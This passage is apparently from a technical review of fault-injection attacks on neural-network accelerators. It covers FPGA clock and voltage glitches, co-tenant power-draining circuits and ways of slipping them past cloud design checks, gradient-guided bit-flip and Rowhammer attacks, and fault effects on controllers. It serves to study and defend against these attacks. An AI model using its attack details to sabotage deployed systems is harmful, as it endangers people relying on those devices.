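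Malik and colleagues ran an image classifier on a systolic array in an FPGA and injected one clock glitch during the comparison for a chosen class. The network then missed that class in 80–87% of cases, while the other classes were unaffected. They report that accuracy fell from 94.7% to between 7.7% and 14.7%. These figures seem to describe the attacked class alone, since subtracting 87 and 80 points from 94.7% gives exactly those two values. If the network has ten equally common classes, as with handwritten digits, the attack would lower overall accuracy by only 8 or 9 points. Someone monitoring only overall accuracy could see a modest decline and not realise that the network was missing most images of one class.

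The argmax step is vulnerable because a single wrong comparison can change the answer, and no later layer can dilute the error. A wrong product in a convolutional layer usually has less effect because it is one of a great many. The comparisons also run in a fixed order, so an attacker who knows when the step starts knows when each class is compared. In *Precision Strike*, Malik and colleagues describe their attack as the first to cause targeted misclassification in such a network on an FPGA. *Deep-Dup* had already done this in the ostrich experiment, but it needed 20 faults, while *Precision Strike* needed one.

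The most vulnerable layer depends on the network, the circuit and the kind of fault, and is not always a later one, so a designer has to find it by testing. Luo and colleagues found a convolutional layer more sensitive than the fully connected layer after it, though errors in the fully connected layer still had to pass through another layer. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* cites an experiment by Etim and Szefer, who glitched the supply voltage of a microcontroller, a small processor rather than an FPGA, and found that faults in early layers caused more misclassifications than faults in later ones.

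### An accelerator that kept its accuracy

Boutros and colleagues tried the co-tenant attack on a much larger chip, an Intel Stratix 10. The victim and the attacker had separate regions, each a little under half of the chip. The victim classified ImageNet pictures, and the attacker could choose among three power-hungry circuits. Two used 36% and 37% of the chip's logic. The third used 33% of the logic and over 40% of the DSP slices and block RAM.

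Even the strongest of these circuits did not reduce the accelerator's accuracy at its safe clock frequency, the highest that the design software guarantees. Boutros and colleagues could also speed the accelerator up by a factor of 1.18 to 1.31 without affecting its accuracy.

The second result helps to explain the first. The guaranteed frequency leaves spare time in each clock cycle as a margin for bad conditions. Running the clock 1.18 times faster shortens each cycle by about 15%, and running it 1.31 times faster shortens it by about 24%. If a network still gives correct labels with that much less time, a voltage drop has to slow the logic considerably before it causes wrong labels. Some signals may also have arrived late without changing a label, because networks tolerate small errors.

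DeepStrike had succeeded with a circuit that used only 15% of its chip's logic. Its board was smaller and cheaper, its DSP slices ran at double speed, and the attacker timed the strikes to hit one layer. On the Stratix 10, the attacking circuits switched on and off at regular intervals. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results, but the two experiments don't show which one does.

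The Stratix 10 result is encouraging for designers who keep to the guaranteed frequency, but running the accelerator faster than that reduces the timing margin that protected it.

Boutros and colleagues also found that legitimate circuits sharing a chip could disturb each other by accident. Many designs save power by stopping the clock of an idle circuit, a technique called clock gating. When the clock restarts, thousands of flip-flops begin switching at once, and the supply voltage can dip much as it does during an attack.

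### Getting the attacking circuit past design checks

The classic power-hungry circuit is the ring oscillator, a loop of logic that keeps inverting its own output as fast as it can. Such loops are easy to find in a design, and Boutros and colleagues report that Amazon's cloud service rejects designs that contain them. Attackers can get around this check by adding a latch, a storage element, to the loop. Luo and colleagues and *Deep-Dup* both did this, and the design software accepted the result. Boutros and colleagues did not need a loop. Two of their circuits stopped and restarted the clock of ordinary logic, using a clock control block supplied by Intel.

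Xu, Meschkov and colleagues (2026), in *PWNN*, used a neural network as the attacking circuit. They built it with FINN, which many designers use for legitimate accelerators. The network has a single layer, and its weights and inputs can take only two values. Multiplying two such values amounts to checking whether two bits match, and a tree of adders counts the matches.

A circuit draws the most power when many of its bits change at once. Xu and colleagues therefore trained the network's weights and two input patterns together, so that switching between the patterns would change as many of the circuit's bits as possible. The network draws moderate power on random inputs, but when the attacker alternates the two patterns, the shared supply voltage drops sharply. AMD's design checks did not flag the circuit, because it consists of ordinary logic and the harmful behaviour depends on the data.

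The targets in this experiment were a 256-bit adder and an encryption circuit, so it doesn't show what the attack would do to another neural network. On a PYNQ-Z2 board, one attacking network corrupted 19.5% of the encryptions. On the larger ZCU104, one active network corrupted 2.8% on average, ranging from 0.008% to 9.7% depending on its location on the chip. Eight networks together corrupted 99.5%.

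Increasing the attack's power sometimes made it less useful. To recover an encryption key, Xu and colleagues needed faults that began in a single byte at one stage of the computation. With the best placement, five attacking networks produced such faults in 13.9% of encryptions, but all eight produced them in only 1.1%, because the disturbance had become too strong and too poorly synchronised. That would probably matter to an attacker who wants to spoil a single comparison in a neural network's argmax step, but it might not matter to one who only wants to ruin the network's accuracy.

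The circuit was also slightly less ordinary than the paper suggests, because Xu and colleagues inserted their own controller between the input and the network to store the two patterns and alternate them quickly. A reviewer might question the controller's purpose. Xu and colleagues argue that more advanced checks, such as machine-learning programs trained to recognise malicious circuits, would also miss the attack, but they did not test any of these checks.

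In an embedded system, a circuit block from an outside supplier could hide such a network. The block would look useful, and a search for known malicious structures might find nothing wrong with it.

### How far the results carry

All of these experiments used real FPGAs and physical faults. They differ in how much help the attacker had in finding the right moment.

| Experiment | Chip or board | Victim | Timing of the attack |
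|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chang and colleagues | Xilinx FPGA | Nine ImageNet classifiers | Up to 10% of the computation cycles |
| Luo and colleagues | PYNQ-Z1 | Digit classifier | Guided by a voltage sensor on the chip |
| *Deep-Dup* | ZCU104 | Five image classifiers and an object detector | Guided by a voltage sensor on the chip |
| Ordoñez and Yang | Kria KV260 | Three ImageNet classifiers on a DPU | Start signal supplied by the DPU |
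| Malik and colleagues | FPGA with a systolic array | Image classifier | One chosen comparison |
| Boutros and colleagues | Stratix 10 | ImageNet classification | Regular on-off switching |
| Xu and colleagues | PYNQ-Z2 and ZCU104 | Encryption circuit and adder | Adjusted through trial encryptions |

DeepStrike attacked a network that only had to tell ten digits apart, but ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 classes also failed in three of the other experiments. The size of the FPGA may matter more than the size of the network, since the one large chip in the table resisted the attack. None of the victim networks controlled or monitored a machine, so the experiments measured wrong labels but not the harm they might cause.

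In Ordoñez and Yang's experiment, the DPU sent the glitch circuit a signal exactly when it started processing an image. A real attacker would rarely have such a signal. The researchers suggest detecting the start from the chip's power consumption instead. Luo and colleagues showed that this can work, but only with no other tenants on the chip besides the victim and the attacker. They left tests with more tenants to future work, and other active circuits would make the power readings harder to interpret.

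The attacks also take practice. Ordoñez and Yang made thousands of test runs to find the vulnerable period, then used 30,000 images to work out which moment affected which classes. Few attackers could do that unnoticed on a machine in use, but they could buy the same product and practise on it. The timing of an FPGA accelerator is so predictable that a schedule worked out on one copy should fit another.

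The strength of a voltage glitch is less likely to carry over to another board. Salami and colleagues found that the lowest safe voltage varies even among boards of the same model, so an attacker might have to adjust the glitch for each one. Clock glitches should transfer more easily because their timing doesn't depend on the supply voltage in the same way. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Ordoñez and Yang prepared an attack on one board and then tried it on another.

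The co-tenant attacks also assume that a cloud provider lets different customers use one FPGA at the same time. In 2020, *Deep-Dup* acknowledged that commercial clouds did not yet support this, and Boutros and colleagues described Amazon's F1 service as renting each FPGA to a single customer. Luo and colleagues left tests on commercial clouds for future work.

Xu and colleagues (2026) present Amazon's newer F2 service and Microsoft's Azure as examples of shared FPGAs. Their paper does not show that either company runs two unrelated customers' designs on one chip at once, and they ran their attack on development boards. Unless a provider confirms that it shares chips this way, the co-tenant experiments are best taken as a warning about a service that cloud providers might offer.

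### Are such attacks practical?

Breier and Hou reviewed published attacks across fault injection in general, looking for the cheapest way to cause each kind of fault in each kind of device. They concluded that individuals can afford enough of these methods for the attacks to be practical in many situations, especially when the attacker can get hold of the device.

Breier and Hou describe some cheap attacks. Two groups used a circuit board costing about $30 to break the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors with voltage glitches. Another group built a device for under $130 that uses clock glitches to inject several faults in succession. More precise equipment costs far more. Breier and Hou estimate about $30,000 for a typical electromagnetic set-up and $100,000 for a laser. They stress that the cheap attacks on processors required detailed knowledge of the target.

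Remote attacks were much rarer. For most combinations of device and fault, Breier and Hou found no published method that worked without physical access. Of the techniques they examined, only voltage manipulation, clock manipulation and Rowhammer could work remotely.

Their assessment mostly concerns whether an attacker can cause a fault and how much it costs. To attack a neural network, the fault must also change the output in a way that is useful to the attacker. Breier and Hou note that most fault attacks on neural networks assume the attacker can choose exactly which bits to flip, and cheap voltage or clock glitches are not that precise. The experiments on the DPU and the argmax step suggest that choosing the right moment can largely substitute for choosing the right bit, so cheap equipment may be enough for an attacker who has learned the timing.

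An attacker who can open a controller and reach its power supply to glitch it can often do something simpler, such as replacing the stored network or disconnecting a sensor. Glitching makes more sense when the device checks its software and weights before running them, because a glitch changes neither. It also suits an attacker who wants the failure to look like an accident, since a transient fault may leave no evidence.

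## Which stored bits matter, and how few flips are enough?

Random bit flips in a network's weights usually do little harm, but a few well-chosen ones can ruin it. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, showed both effects in ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier whose 8-bit weights take up about 93.5 million bits. Flipping 100 random bits reduced its accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Flipping 13 chosen bits reduced it from 69.5% to below 0.2%, close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing. They flipped the bits in software rather than by attacking a memory chip.

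### Why random flips usually do little

Half of the bits in an 8-bit weight are worth 8 steps or less on a scale of 256, so a random flip often changes the weight only slightly. Even a badly damaged weight may be only one of hundreds or thousands that contribute to its neuron's total. Random flips also push the result in different directions and partly cancel out. The label changes only if a wrong class gets the highest score. Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020), in *DeepHammer*, report that a single flip in a quantised weight caused no observable loss of accuracy 99% of the time.

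Attackers who choose which bits to flip mostly target the most significant bits of influential weights. They pick each flip to add to the errors caused by earlier ones.

Protecting the 13 critical bits in ResNet-18 might not stop an attacker, who could look for others. Yao and colleagues tested a similar defence in software on VGG-16, another image classifier. They found the most damaging bits, excluded them and searched again. After ten rounds, the attack was hardly any weaker. A network has many damaging combinations of bits, but they are such a small share of the total that random flips rarely hit one.

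### Searching for the worst bits

Rakin and colleagues found their 13 bits using the same kind of gradients that are used to train a network. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and each weight's gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight. Training uses the gradients to adjust the weights and lower the loss, while the attacker uses them to find bit flips that raise it.

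A weight's gradient also gives an estimate for each of its bits:

change in loss ≈ gradient of the weight × change in the weight when the bit flips

Suppose the weight +5 from earlier, stored as 00000101 with a scale factor of 0.01, has a gradient of −2, so the loss rises as the weight falls.

| Value of the bit | Stored as | Change in the weight if it flips | Estimated change in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
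| −128 | 0 | −1.28 | +2.56 |
| 64 | 0 | +0.64 | −1.28 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.04 | +0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.01 | +0.02 |

The attacker would flip the top bit. Flipping the next one would make the network better, at least according to the estimate.

The complete search repeats four steps:

1. Run a batch of sample images through the network and calculate the gradients.
2. In each layer, find the bit with the largest gradient. If flipping it should raise the loss, flip it, measure the actual loss and restore the bit.
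3. Compare the layers and keep the flip that raised the loss the most.
4. Start again with the damaged network, until its accuracy is no better than guessing.

The trial flips are necessary because a gradient is reliable only for small changes, and flipping the top bit moves a weight by half its range. The attacker has to recalculate the gradients after each flip because later layers now receive different values. If no single flip raises the loss, the search tries combinations of two or more, according to *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023).

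With this search, a network with 20 layers needs about 20 trials per round, whereas testing every bit would take tens of millions. But the search always takes the best next step and never reconsiders earlier ones, so although 13 flips are enough, an attacker may need fewer.

That figure was the median of five runs with different sample images. The larger ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 each needed 11 flips, and AlexNet, an older classifier, needed 17. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, four networks with 8-bit weights needed between 6 and 31 flips. Storing the weights in 4 or 6 bits made no consistent difference.

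To run the search, an attacker must know the network's structure and all its weights, and have some typical inputs. Rakin and colleagues used 256 images for ImageNet. The attacker doesn't need the training data or correct labels, because the search compares the damaged network's outputs with those of the intact one. These conditions are easy to meet if a product uses a network that anyone can download. Rakin and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could flip exactly the bits the search selected, which is much harder.

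The layer where faults did the most damage varied between studies. When Rakin and colleagues flipped 20 bits in the first layer of VGG-16, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, which is no better than guessing. Twenty flips in the last layer left it at 85%. But Ordoñez and Yang had found that clock glitches did the most damage near the end of the computation. One likely reason for the difference is that a glitch corrupts the results of a few multiplications once, while a wrong weight in a convolutional layer affects every position in every image, and later layers can amplify the error. However, Yao and colleagues needed only three flips for VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, and all three were in its last three layers.

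A network damaged in this way usually gives the same answer to almost every input. Yao and colleagues found that an attacker can choose that answer by using sample images from only one class during the search. After 18 bit flips, ResNet-20, a small network, put 99.63% of test images in the chosen class. To attack a network that steers a robot, an attacker would need a loss that measures wrong movements instead of wrong labels.

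### Hitting exact bits in real memory

Yao and colleagues carried out the attack with physical faults on a desktop computer with an Intel processor and DDR3 memory, rather than on an FPGA. They used Rowhammer, which flips bits by repeatedly reading neighbouring memory rows.

The main difficulty is that only some memory cells flip, and their positions vary between memory modules. The researchers therefore scanned the memory, which took about five hours for each of its 16 sections, and found about 600,000 cells that could flip. They then limited the search to weight bits that could be placed on those cells, got the operating system to put the right parts of the network there, and hammered the neighbouring rows.

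Yao and colleagues tested twelve combinations of network and task, including speech recognition. MobileNetV2 needed only 2 flips and ResNet-18 needed 24, the most of any network. Rakin and colleagues needed 13 for ResNet-18 when they could choose any bit. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Yao and colleagues report the smallest number they found rather than a median. Once the scan and the search were complete, every attack took less than ten minutes.

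The attacker in this experiment knows the weights in advance and runs an ordinary program on the victim's computer, without administrator rights. The program can read the weight file but cannot change it. Flipping bits outside the chosen set weakened the attack. On simulated memory with a thousandth as many vulnerable cells, the attack failed on ResNet-20, which is about as small as many embedded networks. ResNet-20 fills so few memory pages that hardly any useful bits could be placed on a vulnerable cell.

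Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, calculate how much the demand for exact bits costs the attacker. Suppose the attacker has scanned one gibibyte of memory, which is 262,144 pages, and one bit in 100 million can flip. The chance that at least one page can flip a bit in one particular position is about

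262,144 × 0.00000001 ≈ 0.0026

or 0.26%. If the attacker needs two exact bits and divides the pages between them, the chance is about 0.0013 × 0.0013, or less than two in a million. For 28 exact bits, it is practically zero.

The attacker's odds are much better if many bits would serve equally well. If any of 1,100 bits on a page would do, the chance that at least one can flip is about 95%. An attacker would therefore prefer a part of the network where almost any flip is harmful.

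### Biases: few bits with large effects

Abumandour and colleagues found such a part in the biases. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its total, and the simple neuron in the earlier examples had none. Many quantised networks store weights in 8 bits but biases in 32, because the bias is added directly to the running total, which is also 32 bits wide.

Suppose the earlier neuron, with its total of 52, also has a bias of 3, so the total should be 55. If the bias bit worth 2²⁰ flips from 0 to 1, the total becomes 1,048,631, and the circuit reduces it to the largest value the next layer can accept. In a convolutional layer, the same bias applies at every position in the image, so all of those outputs stay at that maximum whatever the picture shows.

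In six convolutional networks, Abumandour and colleagues found that random flips in a typical group of biases changed the squared class scores 65 to 12,000 times as much as random flips in a typical group of 8-bit weights. The 8-bit numbers made up 90.3% to 99.8% of the stored bits, so random flips seldom reached a bias, which helps to explain why quantised networks seem so robust. Up to 64 random flips hardly changed the median accuracy of five of the six networks. The sixth, a speech recogniser called DS-CNN, stored 9.7% of its bits in numbers wider than 8 bits, and random flips reduced its accuracy to chance in about a third of the runs.

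When the researchers drew random bits only from the wide numbers, at most 32 flips reduced each of the six networks to guessing in at least 89.8% of the runs. On four of them, a typical successful run needed 2 to 4 flips, while the search by Rakin and colleagues needed 6 to 19. These tests assumed that every selected bit flips.

Abumandour and colleagues then used Rowhammer on a desktop computer with built-in protection against it. ResNet18's median accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.9% to 9.3%, and ResNet50's from 96.1% to 21.6%. The attacker had to know each network's structure and run a program on the same computer, but did not need the weights, the model file or any sample data.

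None of these Rowhammer attacks ran on an FPGA. On an embedded board, the attacker would need a program running on the board's processor, a vulnerable memory chip, and an accelerator that keeps its weights or biases in that chip. The bias attack may also work poorly on a DPU because, as Buccellato and colleagues describe, AMD's software converts biases to 8 bits too.

### Critical bits outside the weights

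A compiled DPU model file contains weights and biases, instructions and settings for the accelerator, and names and tables that the software uses to load the model. Gongye and Fei (2024), in *One Flip Away from Chaos*, tested every bit of such a file.

Their network recognised handwritten digits with 93.12% accuracy, and its compiled file was only 5.8 kilobytes, or about 47,000 bits. The researchers flipped one bit in the file, loaded the altered model on an Ultra96-V2 board, ran it on 10,000 test images, and repeated this for each remaining bit. They used a real DPU and FPGA, but made the flips by editing the file. A separate small computer watched the board and reset it when it stopped responding.

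About 64% of the flips had no effect on accuracy. Another 14.9% caused a minor loss (less than a fifth of the original accuracy), and 4.5% caused a greater loss. The application failed in 8.7% of cases, and the whole system locked up in 8.1%. Gongye and Fei call the bits behind the last three outcomes single points of failure. In their abstract they say these bits make up about 25% of the file, but the figures in the paper add up to about 21%.

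| Part of the file | Size in bytes | Bits that were single points of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the input and output layers, among others | 544 | 7.7% |
| Settings | 1,024 | 13.2% |
| Weights and biases | 568 | 0.3% |
| Instructions for the first convolutional layer | 912 | 22.2% |
| Instructions for the second convolutional layer | 448 | 34.5% |
| Instructions for the fully connected layer | 312 | 34.4% |
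| Symbol table | 432 | 16.1% |
| Names of the parts of the file | 800 | 26.0% |
| File footer | 764 | 39.0% |

The weights and biases contained only about 15 of these critical bits. The most harmful were the top two bits in the biases of the output layer, and flipping one of them reduced accuracy to 46%. Many flips in the instructions locked up the system, probably because they made the DPU read or write the wrong memory. Others left it running but ruined its accuracy.

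Gongye and Fei traced some of these silent failures to scaling factors. Each layer divides its 32-bit totals by a scaling factor to bring them back to 8 bits. AMD does not publish the DPU's instruction format, so to find the scaling factors, the researchers trained several networks with the same structure and compared the compiled files. Files with the same scaling factors had identical instructions, which showed that the software had built the scaling factors into the instructions.

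In one example, a scaling factor of 134 (10000110) loses its top bit and becomes 6 (00000110). Dividing a total of 6,700 by 134 gives 50, but dividing it by 6 gives about 1,117, which the circuit caps at 127, the highest signed 8-bit value. Most other values in the layer also end up at the maximum or minimum, so the next layer receives little useful information.

The researchers also tested this in larger ImageNet classifiers, using a quantisation method that was not specific to the DPU. Flipping the top bit of one layer's scaling factor reduced accuracy to chance for more than half of the layers in ResNet-18 and 35% of those in ResNet-50. A single flip in the right scaling factor can therefore do as much damage as the 13 chosen flips in ResNet-18's weights.

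The overall share of critical bits probably does not apply to large networks. Weights and biases made up about a tenth of this tiny file, but they take up far more space in a classifier such as ResNet50. Unless the instructions grow just as much, critical bits will be a much smaller share of the file. Gongye and Fei found similar shares in a second model, but that model was only 10.1 kilobytes.

The timing of a flip also matters. The software probably needs the names, the symbol table and the footer only while it loads the model, so changing them in memory afterwards may do nothing, but the instructions and weights remain in use. The file format has changed since this experiment, which used version 1.2 of AMD's software.

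Gongye and Fei also stored the same digit network in TorchScript, a common format for ordinary processors. About 41% of the flips were serious, a larger share than on the DPU, but nearly all of these made the program fail. Only 1.6% of all flips lowered the accuracy without stopping the program, compared with 19.4% on the DPU. The researchers suggest that TorchScript fails early because a program has to interpret its code, while the DPU runs compact binary instructions.

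### Flips that change the circuit

A flip in configuration memory can change the accelerator's circuit, whereas the flips discussed so far changed only data or instructions. It can alter one entry in a look-up table, as in the earlier AND gate example, or reconnect a wire.

At many points in an FPGA, a programmable switch selects one of several wires and passes its signal on. Suppose a switch should pass the bit worth 64 in a number to a multiplier, but after a configuration bit flips, the switch passes on a copy of the bit worth 32 instead. The number 40, or 00101000, then reaches the multiplier as 01101000, which is 104. The number 70, or 01000110, arrives as 6. But 5 and 100 arrive unchanged, because in each of them the two bits are equal.

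The wrong connection remains during every later inference, but it causes an error only for some inputs, so a quick test that uses only a few could miss it. Reloading the weights wouldn't help, because the weights are correct.

Researchers often look for a network's weak points by flipping bits in a software model of it, which is faster than testing on hardware. In the experiment on Kria boards described earlier, a trial on the board took about 10.5 seconds, mostly to reload the FPGA, while a trial in software took 2.8 seconds. Buccellato and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same fourteen networks and 500 images. In software, they either flipped one bit of a weight or forced one bit in a layer's output to 1. The table gives averages over the fourteen networks.

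| Place of the fault | No effect | Only confidence scores changed | Up to 10% of labels changed | More than 10% changed | Device halted or crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, in software | 0.1% | 50.1% | 24.5% | 25.2% | 0% |
| Intermediate values, in software | 22.8% | 58.0% | 12.7% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Configuration memory, on the board | 86.1% | 0.3% | 5.9% | 6.6% | 1.1% |

Buccellato and colleagues conclude that software tests underestimate the impact of faults. The table supports this only for faults that had some effect. About 98% of those on the board changed at least one label or stopped the device, compared with about half of the weight faults in software. When all faults are counted, the software tests show a larger impact, since about 50% of the weight faults changed a label, compared with only 12.5% of the configuration faults on the board.

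The two methods also used different number formats, with 32-bit floating-point weights in the software networks and 8-bit integers on the board, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the hardware from the effect of the format. A quarter of random flips changed more than 10% of the labels, which is surprising even for floating-point weights, since only one bit in 32 is the top exponent bit. The researchers seem to have chosen a layer first and then a weight within it, which would select weights in small layers too often and may explain part of the result.

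The experiment still shows what software tests miss. They can't make a device halt or reproduce a broken connection that many layers use. They can also make some networks look safer than others when the hardware makes them about equally vulnerable. The results varied widely between networks in software, but not on the board.

The kind of circuit element also affected how serious the damage was. About 11.4% of flips in look-up tables changed up to a tenth of the labels, and 3.3% changed more. Of the flips in the wiring, 3.9% changed up to a tenth of the labels, and 13.2% changed more. This is probably because a wrong entry in a six-input table matters only when the inputs match that one entry out of 64, while a wrong connection can matter far more often.

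Bit flips did less damage in a circuit built for one network. Souvatzoglou, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks*, used FINN to build a digit classifier with 1-bit weights on an Ultra96 board. They flipped 194,031 configuration bits, one at a time, on the real FPGA. About 94% of the flips had no effect on the output, 5% changed the scores but not the label, 1.1% crashed the circuit, and 0.23% caused a wrong label.

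These figures look much better than the DPU's, but they don't show that FINN circuits are safer in general. Souvatzoglou and colleagues used a much simpler network, and each trial seems to have used a single image, while Buccellato and colleagues counted a flip as harmful if it changed any of 500 labels. Some of the flips that changed only the scores for one digit would probably have changed the label for another. One difference should have made the FINN figures worse: Souvatzoglou and colleagues flipped only bits that the design software lists as essential, fewer than a fifth of the total.

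Fault rates from FPGAs also don't carry over directly to accelerators with a fixed circuit. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) notes that faults arise in different ways in those chips.

Souvatzoglou and colleagues also simulated a flip in every flip-flop of their design at every clock cycle, about 1.5 million cases. Only 0.12% led to a wrong label. The share was 0.45% in the first layer, where most of the errors came from a single 32-bit register that holds the location of the next weights. A flip there makes the layer read the wrong weights, even though every stored weight is correct. Without the errors from this register, the first layer's share would be 0.04%, so protecting those 32 bits would prevent most of the wrong labels caused by flips in that layer. Some flips caused a crash even though they hit a layer that had not started running, probably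 because they disturbed its control logic.

Some systems limit how long a configuration fault lasts by scrubbing, which means regularly checking and rewriting configuration memory. Souvatzoglou and colleagues point out that one classification on their circuit takes 235 clock cycles, much less time than scrubbing usually needs to correct an error. At an assumed 100 MHz, that is 2.35 microseconds. If the repair took 10 milliseconds, the damaged circuit could produce more than 4,000 results before it was corrected.

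An attacker who can't choose individual bits may therefore do better with configuration memory than with weights. On the DPU, 12.5% of random configuration flips changed at least one of the 500 labels. If the effects are independent, six random flips have about a 55% chance of including at least one that changes a label, whereas 100 random flips in ResNet-18's weights lowered accuracy by less than one point. But configuration memory is harder to reach. Rowhammer does not work on it directly, and the flips on the Kria boards came from a program with full permissions. The glitch attack by Chaudhuri and colleagues came closer to what an outsider could do, but it gave the attacker no control over which bits changed.

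## What happens when the network steers a machine?

A classifier can tolerate small errors in its scores because only the highest score determines its output. Many controllers instead output a number, such as a steering angle or a motor speed, and any error in that number goes straight to the motor.

A controller's output also affects its next input, unlike an image classifier's. A wrong movement puts the machine in a different place, and the network has to choose its next movement from there. This feedback can correct the error or amplify it, depending largely on how long the fault lasts.

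### A fault inside a feedback loop

Suppose a vehicle is x metres to the right of the centre of its lane. Ten times a second, a network reads x and outputs a sideways speed u, in metres per second. Each step then changes the position by 0.1u:

x(next) = x + 0.1u

The network has learned the rule u = −2x, which steers the vehicle back towards the centre. Together, the two formulas give x(next) = 0.8x, so the vehicle's distance from the centre shrinks by a fifth at every step.

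| Fault | Starting position | What happens | Ten steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output is too high by 5 | 0 m | The vehicle moves 0.5 m, then returns | about 0.05 m |
| Every output is too high by 1 | 0 m | x(next) = 0.8x + 0.1 | about 0.45 m, approaching 0.5 m |
| The rule becomes u = +2x | 0.1 m | x(next) = 1.2x | about 0.62 m |

The single error is five times as large as the constant one, yet the vehicle recovers from it almost completely. With the constant error, the vehicle ends up half a metre off centre, where the network's correction of −1 cancels the error of +1. With the wrong sign, it moves away from the centre faster and faster, reaching 3.8 m after another ten steps.

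A transient fault can cause the single error, but the other two cases need a persistent fault or a new glitch at every step. The network can recover from the single error only if nothing is in the way. With a wall 0.4 m from the centre, the vehicle would crash first.

The effect of a single error also depends on the speed of the loop. At a hundred outputs per second, each output applies for a tenth as long, so the single error would move the vehicle by only 5 cm, though the constant error would still leave it half a metre off centre. A single fault can have a larger effect when the network plans several movements at once. If one faulty result contained eight movements, all too high by 5, the vehicle would travel 4 m before the next input could correct it.

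One bit flip can reverse the sign of a weight. In the 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the sign bit turns −2 into +2. In the 8-bit format with a scale factor of 0.02, the weight −2 is stored as −100, or 10011100. Flipping the top bit gives 00011100, or 28, which represents +0.56. The vehicle would still drift away, but more slowly than with +2, from 0.1 m to 0.17 m in ten steps. Real networks spread their control rule over thousands or even billions of weights, so a single flip will seldom reverse the whole rule.

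### Learned navigation

*Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) compared brief and lasting faults in two navigation tasks. The researchers simulated the tasks and emulated the faults in software, without using an FPGA or a real drone. The controllers were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more rewards.

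In the simpler task, the controller moved one cell at a time across a grid, trying to reach a goal without entering a trap. Some faults corrupted a value only as the controller read it, which affected a single step. Others flipped bits in memory and lasted for the whole journey. The one-step faults had a negligible effect on the success rate compared with the memory flips because later moves could make up for a wrong one, as in the vehicle example.

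In the second task, a drone flew through simulated indoor spaces. The network received images from a front camera and chose one of 25 movements each time. The drone had no destination, and the researchers measured how far it flew on average before hitting something.

Transient bit flips in the camera image did little harm, since they affected a single frame and neighbouring parts of an image contain similar information. Transient faults in the intermediate values shortened the flights more. Flipped weights did even more damage, because the network reused them within each image and in every later frame. When bits in the intermediate values were permanently stuck, the drone could no longer do its task.

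The last fully connected layer, which directly determines the drone's movement, was the most vulnerable, as it was when Ordoñez and Yang glitched a real DPU. The first two convolutional layers were the least vulnerable, again because later steps discard many wrong values.

Both controllers selected from a fixed list of actions, so some errors could leave their choice unchanged, as in a classifier. The results show the effect of feedback but provide little evidence about networks that output a continuous steering angle.

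Wan and colleagues also tested a defence for the trained networks. They recorded the range of values in each layer, widened it by 10% and skipped any calculation involving a value outside it. If a layer's weights normally lie between −1.0 and 1.2, for example, the check would accept anything from −1.1 to 1.32. When weights had flipped bits, the check doubled the success rate in the grid task and increased the drone's flight distance by 39%. It added less than 3% to the running time.

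A range check misses any wrong value that falls within the accepted range. In the vehicle example, if other weights in the layer were as large as 2, the check would accept the change from −2 to +2, even though that change sends the vehicle off the road. The tests used random flips, but an attacker who knew about the check could search for damaging flips that stay within the range.

Of three 16-bit number formats, the one with the narrowest range tolerated bit flips best. Its highest bit below the sign is worth 8, compared with 64 and 512 in the other two.

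### Controllers that keep learning

Some controllers continue to learn while in use. A brief glitch can corrupt a value they have learned, and the damage can outlast the attack.

Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, demonstrated this with physical voltage glitches on a microcontroller, not an FPGA. The microcontroller ran the traffic lights at a simulated four-way junction, using a table rather than a neural network. The table had a row for each of 256 traffic situations and a column for each of two light settings. Each of the 512 entries was an estimate of the reward that would follow from choosing that setting in that situation, with higher rewards when vehicles waited less.

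Every five seconds, the controller usually chose the setting with the higher entry. It then used the result to update that entry:

new entry = 0.9 × old entry + 0.1 × (reward + 0.99 × best entry for the next situation)

This method is Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. An ordinary error in an entry fades because each update shrinks it by 10%. If the other entries are correct, about 10% of the original error remains after 22 updates.

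An infinite value doesn't shrink with later updates, because floating-point formats reserve a bit pattern for infinity, and nine tenths of infinity is still infinity. The value also spreads, because the update for any situation that leads to the damaged one includes the damaged situation's best entry. The controller then favours the infinite entries regardless of the traffic.

Slooff and colleagues glitched the updates until one positive infinite value appeared in the table, then stopped and let the simulation run for 100 episodes, or about 23 days of traffic. The accumulated waiting time rose from about 133 seconds to about 19,500, and the average queue grew from 7 vehicles to 35. The controller never recovered during the run. The microcontroller didn't halt, so an operator watching only for a crash would have missed the attack.

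By the end, the infinite values had spread to about 20 of the 512 entries, or just under 4%. So few entries could do so much damage because they were for situations that kept recurring at the jammed junction. The figures are averages of three runs on the same simulated junction.

This attack may not carry over directly to an FPGA that uses integers. An 8-bit or 16-bit integer can't represent infinity, so the wrong entry could only be as large as the format allows and might fade with later updates. Slooff and colleagues suggest rejecting infinite values before they enter the table, but they didn't test this check. It wouldn't stop wrong values that are finite, and a glitch might disrupt it.

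### When learning repairs the damage

The grid experiment by Wan and colleagues was more encouraging for controllers that keep learning. They flipped bits during training and then continued to train. A table-based controller and a neural network both eventually regained a success rate above 95%, though the table-based one needed about twice as many episodes. Both used 8-bit numbers, so a flip could not create an infinite value.

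Some bits were permanently stuck at 0 or 1 instead. The controllers could often learn to work around these faults, for example by finding a route that avoided a damaged entry. But above a certain fault rate, extra training did not clearly help.

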